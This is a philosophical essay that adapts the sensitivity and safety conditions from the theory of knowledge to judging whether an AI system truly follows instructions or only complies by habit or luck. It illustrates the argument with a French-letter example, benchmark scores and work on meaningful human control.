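# Safety and Sensitivity Conditions for Reliable Instruction-Following in AI

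## Why one correct response does not show that an instruction was followed

Philosophers devised the sensitivity and safety conditions in the late twentieth century to separate knowledge from lucky true belief. Roughly, a belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false, and safe if the person could not easily have been wrong. "Safety" here does not mean harmlessness. Both conditions concern what happens in situations slightly different from the actual one. They are useful for thinking about AI, since a system can do exactly what a user asked because of habit, chance or some influence other than the request. Applied to instructions, the two conditions describe what else must be true before anyone can call the system reliable.

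A user pastes a French letter from her landlord into an assistant built on a language model and types "Answer in French". The assistant drafts a reply in good French, so she gets what she asked for. But suppose this assistant always replies in the language of the letter, whatever the user types. It would have replied in French even if she had typed "Answer in English", and if the letter had been in German, it would have replied in German even though she typed "Answer in French". A second assistant that does take its language from the instruction might have written the same reply, and nobody could tell from the reply alone which assistant wrote it.

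An act that meets the instruction is *compliance*, whatever the reason for it, so both assistants comply. The first assistant's success is *lucky compliance*, which is compliance that depends too much on chance or coincidence to count as reliable instruction-following. That assistant's habit never varies, but it matched the request only because the language the assistant took from the letter happened to be the one the user asked for.

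The difference matters because developers want systems that follow people's instructions, not just systems that give fluent answers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, states that the assistant "must strive to follow all applicable instructions". It also ranks OpenAI's own rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions above a user's. Quoted text has no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction gives it some. A letter pasted in for reply most naturally counts as quoted text, so the first assistant is taking instructions from the only part of the conversation that has no authority to give them.

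Other statements of the goal are similar. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models discusses how Claude should be helpful to the company, to operators who build on its models and to end users, and how to weigh that helpfulness against other values. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes the aim, roughly, as AI systems that follow our instructions in safe ways, with "safe" in its everyday meaning. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, goes further and says that models should use judgment where their instructions run out, while staying faithful to what people intend. This makes the French-letter problem harder to spot, because a system that fills in what nobody spelled out must still get its direction from the person, but there is less explicit wording to check it against.

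Developers also have a specific reason to expect such cases. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model can produce the "right" outputs in training for unintended reasons, and can then behave in unintended ways in situations unlike those in training. Suppose that every French letter in an assistant's training came with a request for a French reply. Copying the letter's language would then have earned the same rewards as obeying the request, so the training record would not show which of the two the assistant had learned to do.

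### What a single response can show

A *prompt* is everything the model receives before it responds: the typed request, any pasted text, and any standing instructions from the company that built the application. The model writes its response one word or part of a word at a time, usually drawing each one at random from a weighted set of options. Because of this *random sampling*, the same prompt can produce different responses on different occasions. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the responses.

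One correct response can also mislead because responses are sampled randomly. Suppose a third assistant ignores the instruction and answers French letters in French seven times in ten, and otherwise in English. A single French reply from it proves very little. The chance of it giving ten French replies in a row is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%, so ten in a row would be good evidence against this sort of randomness.

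Sending the same prompt again cannot show whether the assistant is following the instruction or has a fixed habit of copying the letter's language. Only a different prompt could do that. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first, and the probability of a French reply is close to 1 under both. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should therefore still think so after a thousand French replies to the same prompt.

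Benchmarks use many different prompts, which is an improvement, though how much it helps depends on the prompts. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe a benchmark of 596 prompts that measures how well models keep to the Model Spec. Each prompt is a short conversation with a note on what counts as compliance. The testers sample a response from the model, and a second model grades it five times on a scale from 1 to 7. A response counts as compliant if its median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models compared, complied on 72% of the prompts, and GPT-5 Thinking, the best, complied on 89%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such requests come up in real use.

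The scores are also limited because they count compliance, and a model can comply for the wrong reason. In one of the prompts, a developer has set up a bot that may respond only with a single haiku, and the user then asks for three to choose from. Because these instructions conflict, a model that merely obeyed the latest message would fail, although a model that always wrote a single haiku regardless of instructions would pass. The French letter with "Answer in French" contains no conflict, so the first assistant would get full marks if it were used as a benchmark item.

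### Possible worlds and counterfactuals

The question of what the first assistant would have done with another instruction is about something that never happened. Philosophers handle such questions with *possible worlds*, which are more or less complete ways things could have been. Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) used them to explain *counterfactual conditionals*, sentences of the form "if P had been so, Q would have been so". Possible worlds that resemble the actual one in the relevant respects are called close or nearby, and *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) describes counterfactual scenarios in these terms.

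The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* borrows an example from Lewis. Olga goes to a party. Boris stays at home to avoid her. Is it true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone? To find out, picture the smallest change that gets Boris through the door, say a change of heart on his part, and look for Olga. She is there, since nothing about her plans depended on him. There are also possible worlds in which Boris goes and Olga breaks her ankle on the stairs, but they depart further from how things actually went, so they don't count against the claim. Lewis's rule puts this exactly: "if P had been so, Q would have been so" is true when some world with both P and Q is closer to the actual world than any world with P and without Q. (Where P is impossible, the rule has nothing to compare, and Lewis counts the conditional as trivially true.)

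As *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) points out, Lewis declined to reduce similarity between situations to a precise metric. This hardly matters for Boris and Olga, but it can matter a good deal for AI systems, because the verdict may change depending on which situations someone chooses to call similar.

### From the stopped clock to sensitivity

On the traditional analysis, a person knows something when it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. The justification condition is meant to rule out lucky guesses. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) gives the example of William, who flips a coin and feels sure, for no particular reason, that it will land tails. If it does, he was right but did not know that it would.

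In 1948, Bertrand Russell described a case that meets all three requirements without being knowledge. A woman sees that a clock reads noon and believes that it is noon. She is right, and she has good reason for her belief, since clocks are generally trustworthy, but this one stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Edmund Gettier made the general point famous in 1963 with two cases in which someone infers a true belief from a justified false one. Around the year 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara had already imagined travellers who head for a mirage and happen to find water under a rock at that very spot. The clock's hands match the hour at that moment, just as the French letter matches the instruction, but in neither case is there a reason for the match to continue.

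Some philosophers tried to repair the analysis by demanding better justification. Others looked for a condition that would rule out luck directly, and in 1981 Robert Nozick proposed the one now called *sensitivity*: a person knows P by some method only if, were P false, she would not believe P by that method. The test is whether she still believes P in the nearest possible world where P is false. For the woman at the clock, the nearest worlds where it isn't noon are ones where she walks past a few minutes earlier or later. The hands still point to twelve and she still believes it is noon, so her belief is not sensitive. A working clock would have shown her a different time, such as five to twelve, so a belief based on it would have been sensitive.

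The words "by that method" are there to handle a case from Nozick, which Alspector-Kelly retells in *Epistemic Closure*. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson looks well and concludes that he is well. Had he been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, to spare her the worry, so she would have believed it anyway. Yet surely she knows he is well, because she can see him. Nozick's answer was to hold fixed the method she actually used, which was looking at him. Looking at him when he was ill would not have led her to think he was healthy. Without some such restriction, a backup method that was never used could count against a good way of finding out.

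Nozick paired sensitivity with a second condition, *adherence*. *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (Stern, 2021), which its author withdrew over a fault in a later technical definition, gives the standard wording: in the closest worlds where P is true, the agent believes P. Sensitivity requires that the agent would not believe P if P were false, but it allows her to miss P when P is true, and adherence rules that out. For example, a clock with a dying display never shows a wrong time but is blank most of the day. At noon it flickers on and a passer-by reads it. If it had not been noon, she would not have read "12:00", so her belief is sensitive. It fails adherence because the display could very easily have been dark at noon, and then she would have formed no belief.

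Most epistemologists today reject sensitivity as a condition on knowledge. Their main complaint concerns remote deceptions. Suppose George sees his hands and knows he has them. If he were the handless victim of a demon who fed him false experiences, he would still believe that he wasn't, so by Nozick's test he does not know that he isn't. George then knows he has hands but doesn't know that he is not a handless victim of a demon, a combination that Keith DeRose called "abominable". Nozick accepted this consequence and gave up the principle that people know a claim if they know it follows from other things they know. He also conceded that sensitivity does not apply to necessary truths, such as those of arithmetic, because there is no possible world in which they are false.

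These objections are serious in their own field, but it is less clear how far they apply to instructions. A user's request need not involve a demon, and the fact that she asked for one thing in particular is never a necessary truth, because she could nearly always have asked for something else.

### The safety condition

In 1999 Ernest Sosa proposed replacing Nozick's conditional with its contrapositive. Sensitivity requires that if P were false, she would not believe it, whereas Sosa's *safety* requires that if she were to believe P, P would be true. These would be equivalent if "if" worked as it does in elementary logic, but a counterfactual can be true when its contrapositive is false. In the party example, it is true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. It is false that if Olga had not gone, Boris would still not have gone, because he would have gone if she had stayed away.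 A belief can therefore be safe without being sensitive. For example, if demons pose no danger in George's world, his belief that no demon is deceiving him is safe because it could not easily have been false, even though he would still hold it if it were.

Taken literally, Sosa's wording makes every true belief safe, because under Lewis's rule the closest world to the actual world is the actual world itself. If the woman believes it is noon and it is noon, then "if she were to believe it, it would be true" is automatically true, even though she read the time from a stopped clock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore recommends directly requiring that P is not false in any nearby world where she believes P. That is what Sosa had in mind, and it correctly counts her belief as unsafe, because in a nearby world she looks at the clock at five to twelve, believes it is noon, and is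 wrong.

Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard defend their own versions of safety. For Williamson, someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. He adds that judging which cases are similar enough may itself depend on whether we are inclined to say that the person knows, so we may need a view about knowledge before we can apply his condition. Pritchard, who starts from an account of luck, requires the belief to be true in most nearby worlds where the person forms it in the same way as she actually did, and in all of the closest ones. His version therefore allows an occasional error in the more distant of these nearby worlds, which Williamson and Sosa do not allow.

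All three versions leave out what adherence covers. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who sees a car coming can safely believe that a car is coming even though she might easily have turned to look at a squirrel and formed no belief about the car. Safety concerns only the worlds in which the belief is present, so the clock with the dying display meets this condition despite the hours when it is blank. This omission will need attention when the condition is applied to acts instead of beliefs, because an assistant that never did anything wrong only because it hardly ever did anything would be poor at following instructions.

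### From beliefs to instructions

Nozick, Sosa, Williamson and Pritchard wrote about knowledge, and the safety and sensitivity conditions have no established form for instructions. Applying them to instructions requires a reconstruction from several literatures, some of which come fairly close. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* applies the safety condition to machine learning, but its question is whether such systems can support safe belief. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the philosophy of luck to AI systems that act correctly but explain themselves incorrectly. That failure differs from the one in the French-letter case, because an assistant could follow an instruction faithfully and still give a muddled account of how it did so.

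The nearest precedent is *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, which draws on Nozick, Sosa and Williamson to set out when people may rely on a recommendation from a language model that they cannot check against the truth. In that paper, a recommendation has more warrant the wider the range of reasonable variations in the circumstances under which it stays supported. The analogy with instructions is imperfect because this stability is good in a recommendation but a fault in the first assistant, which would answer in French whatever the user typed.

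For instruction-following, the act takes the place of the belief, and the instruction takes the place of the fact. This adds a complication that the clock example doesn't have. The time is settled whether or not anyone looks, but an instruction may be vague or may conflict with another from someone of higher rank. Somebody then has to work out what the system was told to do before asking whether it did it for the right reason.

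## The conditions restated for instructions

Nozick's and Sosa's conditions on belief can be restated for instructions by replacing "p is true" with "the system is instructed to do A" and "the person believes p" with "the system does A". A true belief then becomes compliance, and a belief that the person would not easily hold unless it were true becomes an act that the system would not easily perform unless it were instructed to.

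A stands for a kind of act, such as replying in French, rather than a particular string of words. I(A) means "the system is instructed to do A", and D(A) means "the system does A". The sign ¬ means "not", and P □→ Q means "if P had been true, Q would have been true". N is the *neighbourhood*, the set of nearby situations used to assess a condition. M is the *method*, the process by which the system gets from the instruction and circumstances to an act.

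| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Had the system not been instructed to do A, it would not have done A. | ¬I(A) □→ ¬D(A) |
| Adherence | In nearby situations where the system is instructed to do A, it does A. | For every situation in N: if I(A), then D(A) |
| Act safety | In nearby situations where the system does A, A is what it was instructed to do. | For every situation in N: if D(A), then I(A) |
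| Method safety | In nearby situations where the system responds by the same method, it complies with whatever instruction it has there. | For every situation in N where the system uses M, and every act B: if I(B), then D(B) |

Only sensitivity keeps the counterfactual form. The other three conditions are generalisations over N, because Lewis's rule makes a counterfactual automatically true whenever both its halves are true. This was the problem with Sosa's wording, and it affects adherence too. Williamson, in *Modal Epistemology and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, recalls that Nozick did not let the truth of p and the belief in p settle the adherence condition, but required it to hold in close worlds as well as the actual one. Without some such requirement, every case of compliance would count as both adherent and act safe, and the conditions would add nothing.

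In the French letter example, A is replying in French. Sensitivity depends on which language the reply is in when the letter stays in place but the request for French is removed. Adherence depends on whether the reply is still in French when the request stays but anything else that could easily have been different changes, such as the wording, the letter or the random draw. Act safety depends on whether the user asked for French in each nearby situation where the reply is in French. Method safety covers every nearby situation that the same process handles, whichever language the user wants.

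Šuster (2015), in *Knowledge and Conditionals of (Dis)connection*, describes sensitivity as dependence and safety as indication. This contrast applies well to instructions. The reply of a sensitive assistant depends on the request, while the reply of an act safe assistant is a good sign of what the request was. Someone who found only the French reply on the printer could infer that the user had asked for French.

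Holding the method fixed matters for instructions much as it did in Nozick's grandmother case. Suppose a user asks for French, and the assistant takes its language from her request. Its makers have also added a separate fallback routine that copies the language of the letter when the user names none. The letter is in French, so she would have got French even without asking. Simple sensitivity therefore fails, although the fallback was never used. In *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases*, Comesaña distinguishes simple sensitivity from a same-basis version. The equivalent for instructions is that without the instruction, the system would not have done A *by the method it actually used*. The assistant meets this condition because, without the request, it would have used the fallback. Act safety and adherence can take the same restriction.

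### Why sensitivity and act safety are not equivalent

Sensitivity requires that if the AI had not been instructed to do something, it would not have done it. Act safety requires that if the AI were to do something, it would have been instructed to do it. The two conditions are contrapositives, like Nozick's and Sosa's conditions for belief, but one can hold without the other.

Lewis's party example shows where the difference comes from. It was true that if Boris had gone, Olga would have gone, but false that if Olga had not gone, Boris would not have gone. The second conditional is false because of a situation in which Boris goes and Olga stays home. That situation is irrelevant to the first conditional, because a situation in which both go is closer to what actually happened.

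If "the system replies in French" replaces "Boris goes" and "the user asks for French" replaces "Olga goes", the true conditional takes the form of act safety and the false one takes the form of sensitivity. A system can therefore be act safe but insensitive. For example, the habit system, which copies the language of the letter, could work in an office where French letters always come with requests for French replies, so reliably that nothing else could easily have happened. It is act safe there because, in every nearby situation where it replies in French, someone asked for French. But it is insensitive because it would still reply in French if the letter came without the request, a situation that lies outside the neighbourhood.

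An assistant can also be sensitive without being safe. Šuster retells a case from Alvin Goldman in which Sam sees Judy and believes, correctly, that she is in front of him. If she weren't there, nobody would be, and Sam would not think he saw her. But her twin sister could easily have been standing there, and he would have mistaken the twin for Judy. His belief is therefore sensitive but not safe. In an instruction version, the landlord lives in Perpignan and reads French, English and Catalan. If the user had not asked for French, she would have asked for English, and the assistant would have written in English. But she could easily have asked for Catalan, which this assistant would treat as a request for French. The assistant is sensitive because it follows her instruction in the nearest situation where she doesn't ask for French, but it is not act safe because it fails to follow her instruction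 in another nearby situation.

Sensitivity can involve more distant situations than act safety, because it concerns the *nearest* situation without the instruction, however far off that is. Act safety covers more nearby situations, because it concerns every one in which the system does A. Šuster warns against confusing "nearest" with "nearby", since the nearest inhabited planet beyond our own may be far away.

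Williamson thinks the whole contrast rests on a mistake about English. On his view, "would" ranges over the situations relevant in the conversation, and "if" is the material conditional, so a counterfactual is true when its second half holds in every relevant situation where its first half does. Contraposition then always holds. The apparent counterexamples arise because a new supposition brings new situations into the conversation. For example, someone agrees that if she believed there were other people, there would be other people. Then she considers what she would believe if there were none, imagines herself as the desperate survivor of a disaster who still hopes for company, and begins to doubt the first claim too. Similarly, "If it replies in French, they asked for French" can sound right until a colleague says "suppose they had asked for English".

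Whether he is right about English is unsettled, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes the debate between analyses like his and Lewis's as very much ongoing. The definitions in the table do not depend on the outcome, since they state which situations count. Williamson's argument still shows, as Šuster's does by another route, that over one fixed set of situations, the only cases that count against either condition are those where the system does A without an instruction to do A, and these count against both. Act safety is therefore what sensitivity would be if it covered every situation in the neighbourhood and none outside. So whenever the nearest situations without the instruction are in the neighbourhood, an act-safe system is also sensitive.

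### Safety for the method as a whole

Act safety concerns a single act, so it corresponds to what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls local reliability, which is how reliable a method is for a single proposition. Global reliability is how reliable the method is across many propositions, and one of the encyclopedia's examples shows why it matters. Pat draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. The first card reads "Oranges are fruits" and the second reads "America is a province of Australia." Nothing is wrong with her first belief taken alone, since oranges could not easily have failed to be fruits, but her way of forming beliefs is very unreliable.

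*Global Safety*, a paper on how the safety condition should deal with necessary truths, gives a purer case. Paige works out 12 × 13 on a calculator that, unknown to her, is producing answers at random. It happens to show 156, and she believes it. Because 156 is the right answer in every possible world, her belief could not have been false, so it passes a safety test that concerns only that belief. The paper adds a case with a contingent truth. Colour-blind Fred believes that a frog is green in a region where evolution has made all the frogs green and no other frogs could easily have got in. His belief also passes, because the frog is green in all nearby worlds, so the belief could not easily have been false even though he can't tell colours apart.

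Instructions are never necessary truths, but some, like the colour of those frogs, stay the same in all nearby cases. Suppose a company writes "Reply only in French" into the standing instructions of every conversation its assistant will have, and the assistant picks its language at random. Whenever it replies in French, it does what the company told it to do. Its French replies are therefore perfectly act safe, even though it could easily have replied in Italian. Šuster uses Alspector-Kelly's term "far-safe" for beliefs that are safe only because nothing nearby makes them false. The assistant's French replies are far-safe in the same way, so they are no evidence of how well it follows instructions.

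Pritchard and Williamson both respond to such cases by widening the set of beliefs that count. *Global Safety* reports that Pritchard's later version covers any belief the person forms on the same basis in nearby worlds, so Paige fails because she could easily have believed that 12 × 13 is 146. Williamson's version covers beliefs in similar propositions on similar bases. Method safety follows Pritchard's version in covering any instruction the system handles by the same process. A version closer to Williamson's would also include slightly different processes but exclude dissimilar instructions. In judging whether the system safely follows "Answer in French", it would count how the system handles "Answer in Italian" but might not count how it handles "Cancel my dentist appointment". Both versions face the hard question of how finely to divide methods, which belongs with the question of which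 situations are relevantly similar.

Method safety entails adherence by definition, at least across situations where the system uses the same method, because a system that complies with whatever instruction it has will comply when the instruction is to do A. The lottery assistant fails both conditions. Method safety does not always entail act safety, because it does not cover situations in which the user gives no relevant instruction. For example, if nobody has named a language, a system that sensibly replies in French to a French letter breaks no instruction, but it does something it was not instructed to do, which counts against its act safety.

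### When method safety brings sensitivity with it

A method-safe system is also sensitive if three conditions hold in the nearest situations where it has no instruction to do A: those situations lie in the neighbourhood, the system responds in them by the same method, and it has some other instruction there, to do B, which it cannot carry out while doing A. By method safety, the system does B in those situations, so it does not do A. It therefore would not have done A without the instruction to do A, as sensitivity requires.

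Each assumption is needed. Without the assumption that the method stays the same, the fallback routine described earlier can produce a French reply that nobody requested. Without the assumption of a rival instruction, a system may follow every instruction it gets and still be insensitive to "Answer in French". If the user had typed "Keep it short" instead, a short French letter would have met her request even though she hadn't asked for French.

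Method safety guarantees sensitivity only if the neighbourhood contains the changed instruction with the same letter. A neighbourhood can contain different instructions without meeting this condition. Suppose that French letters could easily have come with requests for French and English letters with requests for English, and that no other combination could easily have arisen. The habit system complies with both instructions, so it is method safe. It is still insensitive, because it would fail if a French letter came with a request for English, a case outside this neighbourhood.

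That situation differs from the actual one in a single respect and the pairing of an English letter with an English request differs in two, yet only the pairing counts as close for the purposes of safety. This is because the two conditions use different kinds of closeness. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, following John Hawthorne, assessing a counterfactual means holding history fixed up to the supposed change, whereas a situation can be close for the purposes of safety even if its history is different. When the user sits down to type, the letter has already arrived, so the counterfactual "had she not asked for French" keeps it in French. Safety concerns what could easily have happened, and a different letter could easily have arrived that morning. Šuster mentions the possibility that the relevant situations form scattered islands rather than a sphere around the actual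 world. An office with matched letters and requests has a neighbourhood of that sort, which leaves out the situation that sensitivity requires us to consider.

### Robustness to rewording

Engineers call a system robust to rewording if it still does what the user wants when she phrases the same request differently. "Answer in French", "Reply in French, please" and "The landlord only reads French, so write to him in that" should all produce a French reply. This is adherence, because the request for French stays in place throughout and the question is whether the French reply does too. It could easily be mistaken for safety, since it sounds like being secure against small disturbances. If the tester rewords many different requests and checks that the system obeys each of them, she is testing part of method safety.

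Act safety is the wrong condition here because it covers only situations where the system does A. An assistant might reply in French to the exact words "Answer in French" and otherwise ask the user what she means. It would fail on every rewording, but its French replies would still have perfect act safety because none of those failures is a French reply.

Wedgwood's *The internalist virtue theory of knowledge* (2018) discusses a similar case about belief, Gilbert Harman's example of someone who correctly believes that a politician has been assassinated. A government agency has filled the newspapers with false reports that he survived, but by a fluke she has not seen any of them. If she had seen one, she would have suspended judgement. She was never in danger of believing something false about the assassination, so her belief is not unsafe on that account. Wedgwood's objection is that she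 could too easily have lost a true belief, which he treats as a failure of adherence. An assistant is in the same position if it follows an instruction correctly but an unexpected phrase could easily have stopped it from doing so.

Wedgwood also limits which situations count. In an example of Nozick's, someone recognises the outlaw Jesse James because his mask slips just as he rides past. She could easily have been looking the other way, but Wedgwood does not count that against her, because without the glimpse of his face she would have had very different evidence. The same limit makes sense for instructions. A reworded request gives the system nearly the same information as the original, so a failure on it is a failure of adherence. If a network fault stops a request from reaching the system, the request does not test the system.

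The habit system ignores the request, however it is worded, so it passes every rewording test on a French letter. A tester has to keep the request for French and change the letter to English to show that the system fails adherence, or keep the French letter and ask for English to show that it fails sensitivity.

### Two systems, with numbers

Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 conversations, each with a letter and a request in French or English. Both are French in 9,700 conversations and English in 100, so the two languages match in 98% of cases. Half of the remaining 200 have a French letter and a request for English, and the other half have an English letter and a request for French.

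The habit system copies the language of the letter. It complies in all 9,800 matching conversations and in none of the clashes, so its *reliability rate*, the share of cases from a stated distribution in which a system complies, is 98%. The heeding system uses the requested language but has a random 5% chance of writing in the other one, whatever the letter and the request. It complies in 9,500 conversations, or 95%. The habit system therefore scores three points higher on the usual measure of instruction-following, even though it ignores instructions.

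The table below gives the share of relevant cases that turn out as each condition requires. In the actual case, the letter and the request are both in French, and both systems reply in French. The columns differ in whether the neighbourhood includes the 200 clashing conversations.

| Condition | Habit system, no clashes nearby | Habit system, clashes nearby | Heeding system, no clashes nearby | Heeding system, clashes nearby |
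|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: French letter, request changed to English, reply not in French | 0% | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| Adherence: requests for French that get a French reply | 100% | 99.0% | 95% | 95% |
| Act safety: French replies that the user asked for | 100% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Method safety: requests of either kind that the system obeys | 100% | 98% | 95% | 95% |

Act safety with the clashes included shows how the figures are calculated. The habit system writes in French whenever the letter is French, which happens 9,800 times, and the user asked for French in 9,700 of those cases. The heeding system writes in French 9,320 times, for 9,310 of the 9,800 requests for French and 10 of the 200 requests for English. Its French replies are therefore more likely to be what the user asked for, even though it complies less often overall.

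Its English replies are a much worse sign of what the user asked for. Of the 680 it writes, 190 answer requests for English and 490 are errors on requests for French, so only 28% were wanted. The corresponding figure for the habit system is 50%. The heeding system follows requests for either language equally reliably, and the gap between 99.9% for its French replies and 28% for its English ones comes entirely from how rarely users ask for English. A share calculated for act safety therefore depends heavily on the mix of requests as well as on the system.

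The definitions, however, cover *every* nearby situation, so a system meets adherence, act safety or method safety only at 100%. The habit system meets all three if clashes could not easily happen and none if they could. The heeding system meets none in either case, because its random slips always occur in some nearby situation. The strict conditions therefore favour the habit system when clashes are not nearby and do not separate the two systems when they are. Pritchard's version allows some errors outside the closest worlds, so the habit system might meet it even with nearby clashes, provided they are not in the closest worlds.

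The heeding system's sensitivity is harder to assess, because there is no settled fact about which language a random process would have produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty with a fair coin that nobody tosses. Most people would give a 50% chance that it would have landed heads if tossed, but on the strict analysis that Williamson favours, the claim that it would have landed heads is plainly false, since tails was also possible. By that standard the heeding system is insensitive too, because it *might* have replied in French had the user asked for English, and Šuster takes a "might" of this kind to be enough to deny the "would". A more generous assessment holds the random draw fixed while the request changes. Since the actual draw did not cause a slip, the system would then have written in English, so its actual reply was sensitive. The habit system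 is insensitive on either assessment, because it would have replied in French whatever the draw.

Sensitivity is also the only row that the neighbourhood doesn't affect, because the French letter with a request for English is the nearest situation without the instruction, whether or not it could easily have happened. Reliability rates depend instead on how common such clashes are. If clashes make up a share c of conversations, the habit system complies in 1 − c of them and the heeding system in 95% whatever c is, so the habit system has the higher rate only when c is below 5%.

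## The sensitivity condition and compliance that would have happened anyway

The habit system can have the higher reliability rate while ignoring every request it gets. The sensitivity condition is meant to exclude such systems, and the argument for it has three premises. First, following an instruction means doing what it specifies because someone gave it. Second, if a system does something because someone gave an instruction, the instruction makes a difference to what the system does. Third, an instruction makes a difference only if the system would have acted otherwise without it. These premises imply that a system following an instruction to do A would not have done A without the instruction.

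### Doing it because someone said so

Philosophers of law have long worked on the first premise because they want to distinguish obeying a law from merely doing what it requires. *On Content-Independent Reasons* (Sciaraffa 2008) discusses H. L. A. Hart's observation that a commander may give many orders that have nothing in common, yet mean each one to be a reason for doing what he ordered. Hart called such reasons *content-independent*. Adams, in *In Defense of Content-Independence*, gives the example of a parent who sends a child to bed and, when the child asks why, answers "Because I told you to", which has nothing to do with the benefits of sleep. If the parent had said "Eat your peas", the child would have had an equally strong reason to eat peas. If a stranger had sent her to bed, she would have had no such reason to go. Whether the child has this kind of reason therefore depends on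 who gave the order, and the content only determines which act it is a reason for.

A user wants much the same from her assistant. It should give "Answer in English" as much weight as "Answer in French", and the two instructions should lead to different replies. The landlord, like the stranger, doesn't have the standing to give instructions that carry this weight.

An agent's reason for doing what someone ordered can also be unrelated to the order. In an example from *Rescuing Hart and Inclusive Legal Positivism from the Charge of Inconsistency* (Phillips 2011), Big Bird tells Oscar the Grouch to wash the trashcan. Oscar washes it, but only because dirty trashcans smell and attract rats. On Phillips's reading of Hart, Big Bird's order did not guide Oscar.

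Joseph Raz made a similar distinction for reasons in general. A person *conforms* to a reason if she does what it favours, whatever her motive. She *complies* with it if she acts for that reason. Compliance with an instruction, as defined earlier, therefore corresponds to Raz's "conforming". His "complying" is narrower and close to what people ordinarily mean by *following* an instruction.

The other two premises connect "because" with a counterfactual. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro turned this connection into a test, which Phillips quotes. The test applies to someone who conforms to a rule as a result of appealing to it in her reasoning. The rule makes a practical difference for her if she might have failed to conform had she not appealed to it, but not if she would have conformed anyway.

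Shapiro's test is weaker than sensitivity because it requires only that the agent *might* have acted otherwise. Suppose an assistant ignores requests and answers French letters in French seven times in ten. It might have written in English without the request, so the request seems to pass Shapiro's test. Shapiro can exclude this case because his test applies only to agents who did appeal to the rule. But someone testing an AI system usually doesn't know whether it used the request and is trying to find out, so she needs the stronger condition that the system *would not* have acted as it did without the request.

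### The tracking condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, applied Nozick's conditions to machines in detail. They wanted to explain what it takes for people to remain in control of autonomous weapons and vehicles. Campaigners and governments were demanding "meaningful human control" over weapons without explaining in detail what it meant. Having a person involved is not enough, since her whole task might be to press a button whenever a light comes on.

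They began with a theory of moral responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. On this theory, a person has the control needed for responsibility if the mechanism behind her action is her own and responsive to reasons. A mechanism is responsive if, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it leads her to recognise strong reasons for or against acting and to act accordingly. An agoraphobic man may see that he ought to go out and help someone in the street, but stay indoors because the mechanism behind his behaviour, his phobia, does not respond to that reason. The other circumstances only reveal a disposition of the actual mechanism, so nobody needs to be able to bring them about.

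Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven restated this responsiveness as *tracking*, Nozick's name for the combination of sensitivity and adherence. Suppose a soldier relies on a system to tell her whether children are at a target. The system tracks this fact when it would report children if they were there and would not report them if they weren't.

Their condition requires the system to track both the relevant facts about the world and the moral reasons of the relevant people, and to put those reasons into effect. If the figures at the target were young men carrying explosives instead of children, the system should register the difference, and it should behave differently if that changed the soldier's reasons. The condition allows probabilistic systems, but someone may have to decide how much responsiveness is enough for a particular purpose. A separate *tracing* condition requires at least one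 person who understands what the system can do and knows that others may hold her responsible for it.

They illustrate the failure to track with an image classifier that tells wolves from huskies. It sorts new photographs correctly, but it does so by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not. (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, whose 2016 experiment is the source of the example, chose the training photographs to produce this flaw.) If someone showed it a husky in the snow, it would answer "wolf". To track the animal instead of the background, the classifier would have to meet three conditions:

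1. When shown a wolf, it answers "wolf".
2. If shown something other than a wolf, in a great variety of possible worlds, with snow or with green vegetation, it would not answer "wolf".
3. If shown a wolf, in a great variety of possible worlds, it would answer "wolf".

The second condition corresponds to sensitivity and the third to adherence, but the second is more demanding than the version of sensitivity defined earlier, which concerns only the nearest situation. When a photograph shows a wolf in snow, it is hard to say which situation without a wolf is nearest. The photograph might have been one of the usual husky pictures, with no snow, which the classifier would have got right, or it might have shown a husky in the same snow, which the classifier would have got wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't have to choose between these, because their condition covers a great variety of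 worlds and so requires the classifier to get both right. The nearest situation is easier to identify in the French letter example, because the letter stays the same when the request changes.

The snow misleads the classifier much as the letter's language misleads the habit system, but the two systems fail different parts of the condition. The classifier fails to track a fact about the photograph. The habit system identifies the letter's language correctly, but its replies do not vary with what the user wants.

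### Whose reasons, and which kind

The definition requires the reasons to be human but does not specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a self-driving car should follow society's traffic rules, and possibly not an individual driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. The reasons also need not be good. If a commander wants to carry out an unlawful attack and for that reason knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon still tracks her reasons. Tracking, like sensitivity to instructions, is therefore a condition on control rather than on good behaviour.

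*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges reasons on a scale by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. A car might steer right because the driver intends to leave the motorway, because she is going home, or because she wants an early night to do well at work the next day. Similarly, the user who asks for French wants a French reply, wants the landlord to understand it, and wants him to repair the boiler. These reasons can conflict. If the landlord has just sold the building to someone who reads only English, a French reply gives her what she asked for but makes the repair less likely.

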